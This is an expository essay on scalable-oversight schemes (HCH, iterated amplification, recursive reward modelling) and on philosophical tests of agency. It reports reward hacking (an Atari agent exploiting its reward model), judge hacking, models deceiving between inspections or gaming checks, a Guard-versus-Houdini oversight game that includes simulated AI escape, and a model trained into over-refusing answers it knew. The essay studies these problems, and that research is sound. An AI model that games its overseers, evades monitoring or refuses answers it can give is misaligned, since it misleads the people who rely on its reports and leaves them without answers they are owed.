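Every Mₙ is now well defined. It is a tree with n levels of people and the starting model, M₀, at the bottom. How much M₀ affects the answer depends on what H does. If H asks only smaller questions, Mₙ gives the final answer to every question of size less than n, whatever M₀ was. That is why X could begin by answering at random in the 2018 experiments. If H passes the question on, M₀'s reply comes back unchanged however many levels there are. If H contradicts the machine, the answer flips with each new level, so it never converges.

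When people defer to the machine, the outcome depends on where training started, which the definition of HCH leaves out. A real learner also only approximates each Mₙ, so two training runs with the same H could drift towards different solutions.

### A target that nobody runs

An unlimited HCH needs infinitely many copies of one person, and, as Harth notes, time has to stop for each copy until its replies arrive. Christiano therefore also defines versions that someone could build. For a prediction algorithm P, he defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This is very different from P's prediction of HCH, in which P makes one guess about the ideal tree. In HCHᴾ, P predicts what a human will say after reading P's own guesses, including the bad ones, so P's mistakes affect later answers. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but be easier to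 implement.

Another version, max-HCHᴬ, uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A that maximises the human's evaluation of its output. Neither version can be more capable than the algorithm it uses. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably be as capable as its algorithm, but that HCHᴾ probably could not.

Zhu's FAQ calls the relation between HCH and the trained agents confusing and very commonly misunderstood. It advises readers to picture something like a simple corrigible assistant in each box of the tree, rather than a human, in keeping with Christiano's view that the human isn't essential. No agent at any stage thinks the way an HCH does, since distillation doesn't preserve the tree. The nearest thing to HCH appears during amplification, when copies of an agent divide up a task, but even there the tree is usually one level deep, with networks in place of the lower levels.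 Zhu admits to still being confused about the sense in which an HCH would approve of the agent's thinking.

Not every amplification procedure approximates a tree, either. In an online discussion of the scheme, one reader assumed that round *n* always approximates HCH to depth *n*, and another participant replied with two counterexamples. A procedure that lets the person ask one question of one assistant approximates a chain, and one that involves no assistants and simply gives the model more and more facts looks nothing like HCH. The standard versions do aim at HCH, and the reader and the respondent agreed that, for those, a perfect learner would have the abilities of a tree of depth *n* without having its structure. The earlier count of 1,023 imitated people after ten rounds is the size of such a tree when each person has two helpers.

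### Why the safety of the limit depends on a policy

Hubinger divides the safety of a training method into two parts. Outer alignment is whether we would like a model that was trying to optimise the stated objective. Inner alignment is whether training produces such a model. The target of imitative amplification is HCH, so the method is outer aligned only if HCH is. Hubinger says this probably depends heavily on which humans are in the tree and how they respond to each question and set of replies.

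He is fairly hopeful because the limit consists entirely of humans and designers can control what those humans do, so designers should be able to ensure that all the optimisation comes from the humans. He contrasts this with memetic selection, in which answers spread through the tree because they lead people to repeat them, as cousin_it's universal answer does. He grants that the humans might still carry out a misaligned policy, by accident or on purpose. His main premise, that the limit consists entirely of humans, also fails if each box contains an assistant, as Zhu recommends. Designers would then need a separate reason to trust the assistant.

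Good people are not enough without a good policy, as a proof about the power of HCH shows. Hubinger's later post *Weak HCH accesses EXP* assumes a person who can do any polynomial-time calculation, with help from the model. Weak HCH could then solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, because the person can simulate the computer one step per question. To work out step *i*, the person asks what state the machine was in at step *i* − 1, what symbol it was reading and which symbols were on either side, and then applies the machine's rule. Nobody could follow a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but a step's number has at most 31 digits, so every question is short. Strong HCH, with its pointers to texts of any length, could solve every problem that a computer can decide at all.

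Each person in such a tree does a brief clerical task and need not know what the program is for. If the program is a planner that pursues some goal, the tree pursues that goal, even if nobody in it shares the goal. Designers could tell the people never to simulate programs they don't understand, but that might put some hard problems out of reach. In the extreme case, a tree of people who agree to do only simple arithmetic is safe but useless. Christiano described the same tension, in that a cautious person makes the system weaker but also more likely to serve that person's interests. A later section covers whether good parts make a good whole.

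Some versions of the scheme have a limit other than HCH. Christiano prefers to train the model on the team's approval, and Hubinger finds that the limit is then generally a different tree, in which people alternate with models. The newest model tries to maximise the approval of a person who consults an older model, which learned to maximise the approval of a person with a still older one, and so on. These models might come up with ideas that no human would have had, but they might also learn to produce ideas that merely sound convincing. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee outer alignment for such a tree. The limit could still be HCH if the person scored each answer by how far it was from what they would have done before seeing it. Without something like this, a proof that HCH is safe wouldn't cover Christiano's preferred method even in the ideal case.

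### Does HCH choose anything?

There is a good case that some versions of HCH behave like agents. Suppose Hugh knows that typing "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it, and someone asks HCH for the capital of France. Hugh would type 42, so HCH does too. This example, from a critic of the idea that HCH is a tool, fits the definition of an agent used here because we can predict the reply from the outcome Hugh wants but would get it wrong from the question alone.

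The critic also warned against assuming that HCH would do only what Hugh would do in ordinary life. A person with a trillion dollars to spend might do things he would never do otherwise, and Hugh in HCH has an unlimited staff. So HCH might share Hugh's values and still pursue goals that he has never had reason to consider.

On the other hand, HCH is a rule that assigns answers to questions, and it never types anything itself. It exists in the way that a perfect chess strategy exists, although nobody has ever played it. It has no weights and no training history, so it can't have learned the wrong lesson from training, and nobody can inspect it, correct it or switch it off. If the fixed-point equation has several solutions, there is also no single pattern of behaviour to explain, because one solution might serve Hugh's ends while another repeats the universal answer for ever.

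Whether HCH resembles an agent therefore depends on how someone fills in the definition. If H only halves powers of permutations, HCH is no more an agent than a multiplication table is. If H is a shrewd Hugh who cares about the world, and there is some way to exclude the bad solutions, HCH's answers would be those of an agent. But only something that produces those answers in the world can help or harm anyone, and in iterated amplification that will be a trained model or a team that uses one.

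### From HCH to a trained model

A proof that HCH is aligned, for a particular person and policy, would still be useful because it would show designers that their target is sound. They would know that a model that matched HCH on every question would give only answers that come from trying to do what its operators want.

No trained model will match HCH on every question, though. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for the run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so unless there is a shortcut, any real model must be doing something else when it answers such a question. On easier questions a model may come very close on average, but we can't tell from the average which answers differ. If a model gives ten million answers a day and departs from HCH once in a million, it gives ten divergent answers a day. These would hardly matter if they were garbled sentences, but they might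 if they were well-chosen lies.

Hubinger's comparison of two training methods shows that the ideal limit leaves much about the model M undetermined. Both methods train M to imitate the team and use the team to look for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour in M. In one, the team inspects M at intervals. In the other, M also trains continuously to lower the team's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Both have HCH as their ideal limit, so Hubinger considers their outer alignment the same, but he thinks their inner alignment could be very different. Under the first method, M might become deceptive between inspections and start to hide it, while under the second, M might learn to pass the team's check without meeting the condition it is meant to test. To choose between the methods, a designer needs to know something about M itself, such as whether it selects answers for their closeness to HCH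 or for their effects.

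## Which of the trained agents is the agent in recursive reward modelling?

Recursive reward modelling trains each model to pick actions for their results, so there is less doubt than in iterated amplification about how the trained model is supposed to choose. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) call each of these models an agent in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and the newest is the natural one to single out as the agent. But earlier agents help to decide what the newest one learns to pursue, and they may be copies of it.

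### Reward modelling without the recursion

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more of it. In reward modelling, a second network, the reward model, supplies the reward. The user gives feedback on what the agent has done, for instance by saying which of two attempts is better. The reward model learns to predict this feedback, and the agent trains on its predictions. Both networks train at the same time, so the user can keep correcting the reward model as the agent improves.

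The user only has to recognise a good result. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike says he can tell from a video whether an agent has done a backflip, although he can't do one himself. The agent is also free to find a method the user would never have thought of.

That freedom includes finding mistakes in the reward model. In the Atari game Hero, players get points for shooting spiders. One agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting, and then turn away so that the shot missed. The reward model predicted a hit and gave a reward, and since the spider survived, the agent could keep doing this. A person who is still giving feedback can stop it, but only by noticing that the spider is alive.

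### A fantasy novel in two rounds

For many tasks, the user would not notice if the agent did badly. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, folded proteins, and the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem. They propose training other agents to help the user judge. The user trains the first agent, A₁, alone. In each later round k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user judge what Aₖ has done, a reward model learns from these assisted judgements, and Aₖ trains against the reward model.

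One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so a helper summarises the plot, describes how the characters develop, checks the spelling and comments on the prose. With some details filled in, two rounds might go like this:

1. A₁ learns to summarise chapters. The user reads a twenty-page chapter and two summaries of it by A₁, and picks the better one. A reward model, R₁, learns to predict these choices, and A₁ trains to get a high score from R₁.
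2. A₂ learns to write novels. It writes two drafts of thirty chapters each, and A₁ summarises all sixty chapters. The user picks the better draft after reading the summaries and a few pages of each. Another reward model, R₂, learns to predict which draft the user would pick with A₁'s help, and A₂ trains to get a high score from R₂.

Neither the user nor A₁ writes any fiction. A realistic version would have a separate helper for each aspect of the novel, and some helpers would need helpers of their own. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike describes a user who can't follow the design of a computer chip and asks one helper about its speed and another about the heat it produces. The user may then need help to judge the report on heat. The tasks at the bottom of this tree of helpers have to be ones that a person can judge without help.

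### Copying the verdict instead of the answer

In imitative amplification, X learns to give the team's answer. In recursive reward modelling, the team only gives a verdict, and the reward model is the network that learns to imitate the team. Leike describes this as distilling the whole tree of helpers and people into one model, which predicts the verdict they would give.

| | Imitative amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
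|---|---|---|
| What the team produces | An answer | A judgement of Aₖ's attempt |
| Which network imitates the team | X | The reward model |
| Which network does the task after training | X | Aₖ |
| Where the standard of good work ends up | In X's weights, mixed with everything else X has learned | In the reward model, separate from Aₖ |

Leike and colleagues illustrated imitation of an expert's reasoning with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them. A network that imitates the expert learns to produce the same subquestions. An agent trained by recursive reward modelling could reach its estimate by any method, and the helpers would only have to check the result. Leike and colleagues expected the imitator to be easier to interpret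 and trust, but they thought it might not be competitive.

Leike and his colleagues nevertheless describe recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. After the paper came out, a reader asked online whether it was simply part of Christiano's agenda, since Christiano had already written about applying reward modelling recursively. Leike answered that he wasn't entirely sure. While developing the idea, he and his colleagues had taken amplification to mean imitating expert reasoning, which seemed quite different. Christiano replied that iterated amplification is a very general framework that covers any pairing of an amplification step with a distillation step. He said that recursive reward modelling fits this framework, though he understood that its inventors had arrived at it mostly independently. In his terms, the user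 and Aₖ₋₁ together are the amplified system, and Aₖ is the distilled model.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) mixes the two approaches. A weak model comments on a strong model's answers. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the comments, and the strong model is trained to behave as this copy does, but without seeing the comments. As in recursive reward modelling, the helper only criticises, but there is no separate reward model, and the strong model imitates an assisted version of itself.

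### Whose aims does Aₖ have?

Aₖ fits the definition of an agent better than X does, because Aₖ learns to do whatever brings about a highly rated result, whereas X may give a certain answer only because its team would have given it. Leike and colleagues say that if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimising for, though they later point out that an agent may behave as though it were pursuing a somewhat different reward from the one it trained on. Designers can still test the reward model by itself, since it is separate from the agent. When researchers compared the learned reward with the real score in nine Atari games, the two agreed well in some games, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout.

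The reward model sets the target, but it isn't an agent, because it only predicts judgements. From the second round on, these judgements come from the user and the helpers together, and the user's share of the work shrinks with every round. Suppose A₁'s summaries tend to make sad stories sound dull. The user will keep choosing the cheerful drafts, R₂ will learn to predict this, and A₂ will write cheerful novels for a user who may well have preferred tragedies. To explain why A₂ writes cheerful novels, we would have to look at A₁.

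Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling to a company. Each manager only has to evaluate the people who report to them, with help from other teams, and raises or lowers their salaries accordingly. Managers are evaluated on how their teams perform, and this pattern continues up to the chief executive. The user teaches employees to do their jobs, teaches managers to evaluate, and gives the chief executive instructions. If everyone is very good at their job, the company can solve problems that no single person could solve or even judge.

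Leike and colleagues say that the agents in their scheme may share parameters, or may be copies of one agent in different roles, unlike the auditor and the accountant in an ordinary company, who are different people. "A₁" and "A₂" would then name two jobs that one network does, and training it for one job would change how it does the other. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, warns that when a model judges itself, the part that acts and the part that evaluates may adapt to the same errors, so the training needs evidence that is independent of both. The user's direct judgements provide such evidence, but only about the simple tasks at the bottom of the tree.

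### Easier to judge, with nothing left out

The scheme can work only if judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues assume this is true of many tasks and draw support from the theory of computation. Suppose someone wants a round trip through 20 towns that visits each town once, using only the roads on a map. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ orders to try, but anyone can check a proposed trip in 20 steps. In logical notation, the agent shows that ∃x φ(x) ("there is an x such that φ(x)") is true by finding such an x, and the user checks φ(x).

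A helper makes it possible to judge more complicated claims, of the form

∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

which means that there is an x such that φ(x, y) holds for every y. A₂ proposes x, A₁ replies with a particular y, and the user checks φ(x, y). Let x be a novel, y any passage in it, and φ(x, y) the statement that the passage is consistent with the rest of the story. The user can't check every passage, but A₁ can pick out the most suspicious one, and if that one is consistent, the others should be too. Each further agent adds another quantifier. Basically every formal statement that mathematicians care about can be written with a finite number of these alternations, so Leike and colleagues suggest that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

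In this analogy, the evaluation depends heavily on which passage A₁ picks. Suppose the hero's magic sword shatters in chapter 3, and he draws it again in chapter 20. The statement "every passage is consistent" is false, but if A₁ picks some other passage, the user will find nothing wrong and approve the novel. If A₁ is a copy of A₂, it may well overlook the same contradictions that A₂ overlooked while writing.

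Leike and colleagues acknowledge that checking a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as working it out. They suggest that the user also ask the agent for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) concludes that when it is harder to verify an answer than to find a plausible one, larger or more varied judges don't make supervision trustworthy. Leike doubts that his method suits moral philosophy. He told the Future of Life Institute that he could judge whether a book on the subject was original or interesting, but didn't know how to judge whether it had changed his values in the right direction.

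The evaluation also has to be complete. If the user and the helpers forget one aspect of the result, Aₖ may optimise it in an arbitrary direction. For instance, if nobody checks for plagiarism, A₂ may learn to copy a good plot instead of writing one. Leike and colleagues propose using one agent to suggest how to divide up the evaluation and another to point out what is missing. In the interview a year later, Leike said he pictured human experts writing the lists of evaluation criteria at first, and guessed that three to five levels of recursion would be enough for a lot of tasks.

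### The book summaries of 2021

The best-known attempt to build something like this came from an OpenAI team that included Leike and Christiano. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into short sections. The model summarised the sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the team trained a reward model on the comparisons. At the higher levels, people judged each summary only against the shorter texts it was based on, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting the same kind of data from people who had read the books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

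Wu and colleagues say their book summarization method counts as recursive reward modelling if we think of the lower-level summaries as help for the person judging the higher-level ones. One network wrote the summaries at every level, so the helper and the agent differed only in their place in the tree of summaries. Training rewarded each summary separately and passed no reward between levels. The model therefore had no incentive to slant a chapter summary to get a better score for the book summary. A project that rewarded the whole tree for the final summary would create that incentive.

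Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries by people. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single step, because the mistakes from every level added up. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand in a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A person who compares the next summary with this one can't catch the mistake.

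More training at the higher levels did not solve the problem. Models trained only on the first part of each tree did about as well as models trained on all of it, and the last large model trained on full trees was noticeably worse than the one before.

### Does help make a better judge?

Assistance can help people find more faults. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) said that the company's main direction was based on recursive reward modelling. OpenAI had trained a model to criticise its own summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The criticisms also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead. But OpenAI warned that such assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 paper that looks back on this research, adds that critics sometimes invent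 problems, and that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise.

*Human-AI Complementarity* shows in detail how much of the resulting judgement is the person's own for one task, in which people checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right about 80.6%. When the raters checked only the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, the combined accuracy of the AI and the raters rose to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found.

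Also showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict was less useful. They did better than unaided raters where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. When the researchers repeated the experiment after the raters had gained experience, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate. In recursive reward modelling, a user who accepts Aₖ₋₁'s verdict passes it on to the reward model as a human judgement, so Aₖ learns to satisfy Aₖ₋₁.

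Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, added further layers of judging. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice tests, including one in school mathematics. People who worked alone got 66% of the mathematics questions right. People who first saw two of these attempts got 83%, those who also saw two critiques of the attempts got 91%, and those with one more layer got 94%. Much of this gain came from the extra work. The final layer took about as much effort as seven separate attempts, and a majority vote among seven attempts would have scored 86% without any critiques.

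The improvement was less steady when people judged a model that was better at the task than they were. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 44% alone and 69% after seeing two of the model's answers. Adding the model's critiques raised their score to 70%, but another layer of critiques lowered it to 66%. Models that judged their own work mostly failed to improve. When one of them was given two wrong answers to a question, it found the right answer only 1.1% of the time. This is discouraging for a scheme in which copies of an agent help to judge that agent.

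### Do mistakes grow along the chain?

Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by Aₖ₋₁ lead to larger ones by Aₖ, or whether training can reduce them, for example by using several helpers or by training agents to look for mistakes. If the mistakes can grow only up to a limit, and reward modelling itself produces aligned agents, an argument by induction like Christiano's would apply to every agent in the chain.

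Recent experiments suggest that the answer depends on the kind of mistake. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with various judges supplying the reward. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model usually learned that answer only for that question, and about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A judge's doubt about a whole category did much more damage. One strict judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct, and it rated "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic at 96%. In a training set of 750 questions, it rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then refused to answer 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly.

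The model could still name the capitals. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. It had also become stricter than its judge, refusing most of the answers the judge would have accepted. In a chain of agents, a model like this would help judge the next agent.

Adding more judges may not help much. When Yue and Vance used a majority vote of five judges, the two models they trained still lost 85% and 95% of these answers, because the judges had the same doubt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes Kohli's analysis of nine leading models from seven families, which found that their nine votes together were worth only about two independent ones.

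There is also a mathematical model of the chain as a whole. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each round as a game between a trusted overseer, the Guard, and a stronger system that tries to evade it, which they call Houdini. If their ratings at this game on the Elo scale are G and H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

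A system that passes becomes the next Guard. The chain succeeds only if every Guard wins, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the gap at each one but creates more opportunities to fail.

Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first Guard, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. The table gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds if a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, because overseeing is easier than evading, and if it has no advantage.

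| Steps | Guard has a 400-point advantage | Guard has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

With the advantage, two steps are better than one, because each Guard then wins 76% of the time and both win about 58% of the time (0.76²). Without it, each extra step lowers the chance that every Guard wins. The chain helps only if overseeing is easier than evading at equal ability, which is close to Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging is easier than doing.

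Engels and colleagues then measured how well various language models play four such games. For a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of steps, they estimate a success rate of 51.7% when the Guard judges a debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. Even the debate result is poor, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Larger gaps lower the estimates further.

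The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may matter more than the size of the gap in ability between model and judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics with other models as judges. The judges accepted more and more answers, while accuracy on new problems stayed roughly flat or fell. One of the better judges accepted a solution whose only error was in the last step, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. How deeply a model fooled its judge depended mainly on how well the judge could tell right from wrong answers. In two comparisons planned in advance, the fooling began sooner in the pair with the larger gap in the judge's favour. But the study had only 12 pairs of model and judge, too few to rule out an effect of the gap.

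Engels and colleagues' estimates also assume that the steps are independent, and they say that dependencies could make errors better or worse. If two steps are independent and each succeeds 76% of the time, both succeed 58% of the time. If the same hidden flaw would defeat both Guards and nothing else would, both steps succeed 76% of the time, because the second adds no new way to fail. But if a system can pass the first step with a blind spot that makes it a worse Guard, the chance that both succeed falls below 58%.

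## By what test would a person and many model copies count as one agent?

Leike and colleagues compare a user and a tree of helpers to a company, and people often talk about companies as if they were agents, as when they say a firm wants to enter a new market. Engels and colleagues instead count every overseer in a chain as a separate player, although all could be copies of one network. To choose between these ways of counting, we need a test for agents. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, which give different results for the distilled model, the amplified system and the training loop.

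### Prediction from beliefs and desires

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. With the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its material make-up. With the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires.

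The intentional stance has to yield predictions that we couldn't easily get otherwise. Without that requirement, the test would seem to count everything as an agent. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. But we knew that already, and we picked the beliefs and desires to fit.

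The permutation network from the 2018 experiments fails the test for the same reason as the lectern. We could say that X wants to give correct answers and believes that σ¹³(1) is 5, but anyone who knows that it has learned to compute powers of a permutation would predict the same answer. A capable personal assistant is a better candidate. If a client tells A[10] that her flight now lands at noon, we can predict that it will move her ten o'clock meeting, tell the other participants, and leave her four o'clock meeting alone. We couldn't work this out by reading the weights, and knowing the training procedure wouldn't help much.

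H and the copies can pass the test together. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss something if they didn't see that he could have ordered the same 500 shares of General Motors by moving quite differently, with the same effect on the market. Similarly, H could split the planning of a trip among three copies or thirty, and the client would get much the same itinerary. Someone who knows what the client wants can predict the itinerary without knowing who asked whom.

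The training loop does worse on this test. An engineer already expects X to move closer to the team because the algorithm is designed to make that happen, so we don't need to say that the loop wants X to match the team to predict it.

By Dennett's test, H, each copy, and the whole team could all be agents at once, because he says that one real pattern does not rule out another.

### When a group has views of its own

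In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List defines an agent as something with states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. He argues that some organisations meet these conditions. Economists can't make sense of what firms do without treating them as agents, and he takes this as a provisional reason to think that firms really are agents. But he doesn't count the pedestrians on a street as an agent, and when workers strike together, he counts only the individual workers as agents.

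A team has a better claim than a crowd to count as one agent if its views can differ from those of its members. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows how this can happen in a company owned by three employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay.

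| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each employee's views are consistent. But a majority accepts each of the three premises and everyone rejects the conclusion that follows from them, so the group's view is inconsistent. The employees keep the rise if they vote only on the conclusion, but give it up if they vote only on the premises, although none of them favours giving it up. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee a consistent group view if it gives every member equal weight and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

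Suppose that three copies of A[1] replace the employees and that each has read different documents. (If they had all read the same ones, they would probably vote alike.) Decomposition means asking the copies about parts of the problem, so H collects a majority on each of the three subquestions and recommends the guard. Yet each copy would have advised against the guard if H had asked the whole question. We can't predict the recommendation from the copies' opinions of the plan without also knowing the team's procedure. This is a good reason to say that the team has a view of its own.

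H can also overrule a majority, so the team can avoid inconsistency more easily than a committee of equals. But the more H does this, the more the team looks like one person with advisers.

Moen, a political theorist, doubts that treating groups as agents helps us predict them, because members may vote strategically. Employee 1, who opposes the pay cut, could pretend to think the danger is minor. That would flip the majority on that premise, and the company would keep the pay rise. To predict this, we would have to know what employee 1 wanted. A copy that cared about H's final recommendation could do the same, so the case for treating the team as one agent is strongest when the copies simply answer the questions they get.

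### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. By this definition, a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

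Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it meant to go 75% of the time and slides the opposite way the other 25%. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose the experimenters now put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. If the mouse is an agent, it will start to head left. The experimenters can also make the mouse's choice irrelevant, so that it lands in the same square whatever it does. An agent should then stop responding to changes in where the cheese is.

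Suppose a booking website changes so that the button marked "confirm" now cancels the booking. The assistant scheme could adapt at three steps.

One is H's choice of subquestions. If someone tells H about the button, H can warn the copies or ask one of them to check every booking. The team then passes the test because of H. A team in which H is a fixed program, as in the 2018 experiments, can't adapt this way.

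Adaptation could also happen in the model's own computation. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater on in a cold room even if the heater started to cool the room. They say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning, because a policy can't change once training is over. A copy of A[1] that has no information about the change will also go on pressing "confirm". But a modern language model can read a warning and press a different button. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a human in words that an action now has different consequences. If that helps humans pass the test, it should help language models too, even though their weights stay the same.

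Finally, the scheme could adapt in training. With imitation, the next model learns to avoid the button only if the team has already started to avoid it. With approval, the team may see that bookings have disappeared and give low ratings, so the next model will learn to do something else, even if nobody finds out what was wrong. Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning process as an agent for this reason. They also count a thermostat as an agent if we include its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

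The causal test can also give different numbers of agents for the same system. In actor-critic learning, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward each would bring. A detailed model has two agents, because the actor aims to choose actions the critic rates highly and the critic aims to predict accurately. A coarser model has one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. The reward model in recursive reward modelling would also be an agent by the detailed standard, if we include its training, although it only predicts judgements.

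When Kenton and colleagues applied their method to a human and a robot that share a goal, it assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They consider this a mistake and hope to fix it. If H and ten copies all wanted exactly what the client wants, the method would also wrongly count them as one agent, so it is worst at telling team members apart when they are perfectly aligned.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more basic objection. The method needs a diagram with separate variables for the rules that the other variables follow, such as the mouse's habit of heading right. Someone could draw essentially the same system without these variables, and the method would then find no agent in it.

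### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every test for agency depends on choices like this. They take an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. An observer has to choose how to apply each criterion. When a person uses a stick, we can draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. We can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, unless we have a principle that excludes such goals. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if adapting means any change in output, but not if it means a change in the rule itself. Whether the model that reads a warning about the button is adapting depends on the same choice.

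In the assistant scheme, we can draw the boundary around H, so that the copies are tools, like the stick. We can draw it around the whole team. Or we can draw it around one copy, in which case H is part of the environment that sends it questions.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but some may still be better than others. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and its speed relative to the road is still a useful fact. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose a frame. Dennett similarly says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective matter.

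| Test | Distilled model | Amplified system | Training loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Yes for a versatile assistant, no for the permutation network | Yes, if its aims predict its answers better than its procedure does | No, since its design predicts as much |
| Group agency | Not a group, though an assistant might meet List's conditions alone | Yes, if it forms consistent views and acts on them | No, since it has no views apart from the team's |
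| Causal test | No if it can't respond to the change, arguably yes if it can read about it | Yes, if H finds out about the change | Yes, if training responds to results |
| Frame-dependence | Depends on what counts as adapting | Depends on whether the copies are members or tools | Depends on whether the boundary includes the designers |

Dennett's test and the causal test of Kenton and colleagues disagree most sharply. Suppose that A[10] has never heard about the new button. It is still an agent under Dennett's test, because we can explain why it keeps pressing "confirm" by saying that it wants to book the meeting and falsely believes this will do it. Under the causal test, the agent is whatever would change course, which here is H or the training loop. Dennett's test is better for predicting what A[10] will do this afternoon, while the causal test is better for predicting what next month's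 model will do if the team starts to approve of different things.

### Are ten copies one agent or ten?

We also have to decide how many agents there are when H sends parts of a task to ten copies of A[1]. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss a similar question about where the minds are in language models, if there are any. They compare the main candidates and note that the question arises even for people who regard talk of such minds as a useful fiction.

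If each set of weights is one individual, the ten copies are one individual. The usual objection is that a model behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. Counting by hardware is worse, because a data centre in New York may process the start of a conversation and one in Texas the rest, while a single chip handles several conversations at once.

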